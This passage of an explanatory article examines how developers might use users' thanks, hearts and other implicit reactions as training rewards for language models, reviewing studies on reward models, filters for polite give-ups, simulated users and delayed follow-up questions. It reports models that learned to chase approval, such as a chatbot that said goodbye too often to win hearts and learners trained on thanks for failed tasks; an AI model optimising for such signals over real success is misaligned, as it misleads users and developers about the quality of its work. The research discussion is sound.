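2. If the user reacted, the method counts the answer as liked. If not, it uses the formula to work out how likely the user was to have liked it.
3. It trains the preference network on these estimates. An answer with a 62 per cent chance of being liked counts as 62 per cent of a good example and 38 per cent of a bad one. It trains the other network in the same way on whether the user was inclined to react.
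4. It recalculates the estimates with the improved networks and repeats the process. At the end, the preference network serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three public collections of answers with explicit ratings. They hid the ratings, simulated users' reactions from them, and checked how well each reward model recovered the originals. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each one explained (R²):

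| Collection | No reaction counts as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM improved greatly on the simplest approach, especially when reactions were rare, but only slightly on the best competitor. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, another language model judged 93 per cent of the Qwen model's responses safe when it was trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 84 per cent with the simplest approach and 91 per cent with the best competitor.

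These results have limited relevance to real logs. The simulated chance of a reaction depended only on whether the rating was high, so the experiments left out the difference between factual questions and open conversation that the method is meant to handle. A real log also shows only the product of the two chances. Users who like 80 per cent of answers and are inclined to react to 60 per cent leave as many reactions as users who like 60 per cent and are inclined to react to 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that their correction is unbiased if the estimated chances are right, but the log alone may not be enough to estimate them correctly.

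The method also doesn't account for reactions given out of courtesy. Step 2 treats every reaction as proof that the user liked the answer, an assumption Wang and colleagues list among their limitations, with accidental clicks as the example. A developer who applied the method to thanks would not treat a lack of thanks as a sign of dislike, but would take all thanks at face value, and both choices favour the model.

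A natural extension, which the paper doesn't test, would include the chance that a user reacts despite disliking the answer. With the earlier invented rates of 60 and 50 per cent, an answer that received thanks would count as 83 per cent of a good example instead of a whole one. But the developer would first have to measure the real rates, because sincere thanks and merely polite thanks look the same in a log.

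### Waiting for a clear verdict

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a filter designed to keep courteous reactions out of training. Each day, a language model small enough to run on a phone attempted 30 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user commented on each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

The judge was a second small model that was given the request and the user's reaction, but not the result. It could answer 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong), 0 (wrong) or "unclear", and reactions it marked unclear had no effect on the learner's training. Kongsilp built three versions of the judge. The first was trained on existing labels that put both thanks and praise at the top of the scale, and it gave full marks to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own".

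The second version learned from a larger model's labels but still made this kind of mistake. In one case, a user wanted loafers in a particular size and the learner bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge scored this 100, and the failed attempt became training data.

In the third version, the judge first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort, settling for less and moving on without comment don't count. The judge scores only clear verdicts. The learner trains on the attempt only if the judge is confident in both the decision and the score.

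Kongsilp ran the second and third versions on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of polite give-ups and polite complaints classified as success fell from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. The share of plain acceptances, such as "Ok, that works", that the judge classified as approval also fell, from 70 to 59 per cent. The filter removed nearly all the misleading thanks but also lost about one in six of the sincere acceptances that the older version had kept.

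The effect on learning was more mixed. The learner scored about 13 out of 100 on test purchases at the start, and about 62 after training only on attempts that had really succeeded. With the second version of the judge, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because the learner had trained on one to three polite give-ups. With the third version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after a single give-up on the first night.

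Two things weaken this comparison. When Kongsilp gave the second version training settings closer to the third's, two of five runs collapsed instead of three, and five runs are too few to tell two collapses from one. The third version's instructions also included an example almost identical to the failure that prompted its design, so the test on recorded reactions wasn't fully independent.

The four good runs then dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the runs trained on true successes stayed at about 62. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day and rejected roughly nine in ten good ones. Kongsilp doesn't know whether accepting so few attempts caused the decline. In an earlier experiment, runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks.

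Even a perfect filter for sincerity can't catch failures that users don't notice. In a second set of experiments, the learner handled customer service for airlines and shops, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had changed their bookings correctly. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the agent warmly, although the flights were still booked. The judge correctly took such thanks as sincere, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted had failed. After training on the accepted conversations, the larger of the two learners completed 4 per cent of test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Its score also fell, to 13 per cent, when it trained only on true successes, so training on failed conversations can't explain the whole drop.

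The filter also mainly targets thanks for the effort. Its instructions count "Great, now can you also..." as approval at half weight, although "great" may only mark the end of one request before the next. They leave it unclear how to interpret "great, thanks, bye".

### Do simulated users say thanks as people do?

Kongsilp's experiments used only simulated users. In the later shop experiments, Kongsilp set how often users would give up politely and had Google's Gemini model write their words. Whether the filter would help as much with real users depends on how often they thank a model that has failed them.

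Simulated users appear to be too polite. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the same online shopping tasks to simulated customers and to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than the people. The people ended each chat by clicking a button, so they didn't need to say thanks before leaving, which may explain part of the difference. The button also means the study can't be used to compare how people and simulators say goodbye.

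In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. Similarity in communication style, which includes politeness, was scored out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 87 against each other, while the closest of the main simulators scored 61. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly after an error instead of objecting. They also rated the conversations more positively than people did. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

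*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found more politeness, hedging and face-saving in simulated users' messages than in those of real users, who wrote mostly about practical matters such as deliveries and problems after a purchase. This bias is easy to miss in a single chat because one polite customer is believable. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole collections of simulated and real chats, which can reveal that too many of the simulated customers are polite.

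If real users thank a failing model less often than Kongsilp's simulated ones, the filter has fewer mistakes to prevent. It may also have less feedback to learn from, since real users often say nothing. The human participants in these comparisons are also an imperfect standard, because they were playing customers with invented problems. A developer should rerun the filter on a sample of real chats with known outcomes before relying on its error rates.

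### Comparing users with their own habits

A simpler approach is to judge each user's thanks against that user's usual behaviour, which would remove the false pattern created by pooling polite and blunt users in one log. Thanks from someone who ends nine chats in ten that way would hardly change the label, while thanks from someone who rarely says it would count for more. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists differences between users as one reason reward models draw false conclusions from observed preferences.

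Researchers have tested personal baselines on ratings, but nobody seems to have tested them on thanks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, had a language model predict how Chinese users had rated individual answers from 1 to 5. In a test with 20 users, its agreement with the real ratings was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.28 when the model also received a summary of each user's earlier ratings and requirements. Adjusting the predictions to each user's scale, for instance by shifting them to match that user's past average, brought it to 0.34.

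A simpler version compares a message only with the same user's previous one. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Fluent Responses* on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. In one, a user asked for an Instagram profile text and then wrote only "SHORTER". A program that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0 at finding dissatisfied turns when given only the current message, barely above the 17.8 expected from guessing. It scored 32.8 when also given the previous message. But a small trained classifier scored 33.1 from the current message alone, and adding the previous message didn't improve its score.

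Personal baselines require a history for each user, which new users don't have and others may not want a company to keep. They can also discount sincere thanks. If a user says thank you every time because every answer has been good, comparing each thank-you with their own average will make it look like habit.

### Setting last turns apart

A developer can also weight thanks in a user's last message less than other thanks, or ignore them. No one has reported testing this in training. Doing so would affect a large share of all thanks, because users mostly say thanks as they leave. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* found that thanks became more common up to the fourth turn, with no significant increase after that, so counting turns isn't a good substitute for finding the end of a chat.

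Discarding users' last messages altogether would be a mistake. Some, such as "that fixed it, thanks", contain the most useful evidence in the log, and others are complaints from people who are giving up. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* found that expressions of frustration, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue.

Removing only the conventional words and keeping the rest is safer. "Thanks, the build works now, bye" would become "the build works now". The drawback is that a delighted user who wrote only "thank you so much!" would no longer count. A developer also can't be sure a message is the last one until some time has passed, since users may return to a chat the next day.

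### Hearts only for helpful answers

Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye too often when Meta trained it on heart reactions. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, but they left this for future work.

Requiring a minimum helpfulness score can change which reply wins under a weighted sum, as an invented example shows. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts 0.3. A useful answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts, a total of 1.20. A premature goodbye scores 0.9 and 2.5, a total of 1.38, so the goodbye wins. If hearts count only when a reply scores at least 1.2 for helpfulness, the goodbye gets no credit for its hearts and the useful answer wins. Han and colleagues expect that such a rule would still allow a goodbye when the user is ready to leave, because the helpfulness model should then score it high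 enough.

The rule would be only as good as the helpfulness model, which was trained on judgments from the paid annotators whose priorities Han and colleagues wanted to look beyond. A wrong answer that sounds helpful would pass the threshold, and a warm tone could then give it an advantage over a plainer correct one. A high threshold would make hearts almost irrelevant and discard sincere ones, especially in companionship chats, where a kind sentence may be just what the user wanted but score low on helpfulness.

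### Asking about the result later

Someone has to ask the user the next day whether the cake baked through, because none of these measures can show that. The question should name the result, such as "Was the middle of the cake done after the time we suggested?" It should be as easy to answer no as yes, because wording can strongly influence replies.

No study seems to have compared such delayed answers with the thanks that users gave at the time. Zhou and colleagues asked participants about a specific result, but straight after the chat. Participants could say that the task had failed, had partly or fully succeeded, or had been impossible under the company's rules. The last option helps distinguish a poor answer from an accurate one that the user didn't want to hear.

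Kongsilp proposes watching what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. This is also untested in that setting. It doesn't require asking users anything, and people don't usually keep the wrong shoes out of politeness to a program. But some will keep them because returning them is too much trouble, and companies can't see what users do with most advice.

Delayed questions produce results slowly, and few people may answer them. At a response rate of 5 per cent, a developer would have to ask 20,000 users to get 1,000 replies, and those who reply may be the most pleased, the most annoyed or the most polite. The developer also has to store a link between the user and the old answer. These problems rule out asking about every chat, but a random sample could be enough to estimate how often users said thanks for answers that later failed. The developer could then use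 that rate to decide how much weight to give thanks in the rest of the log.
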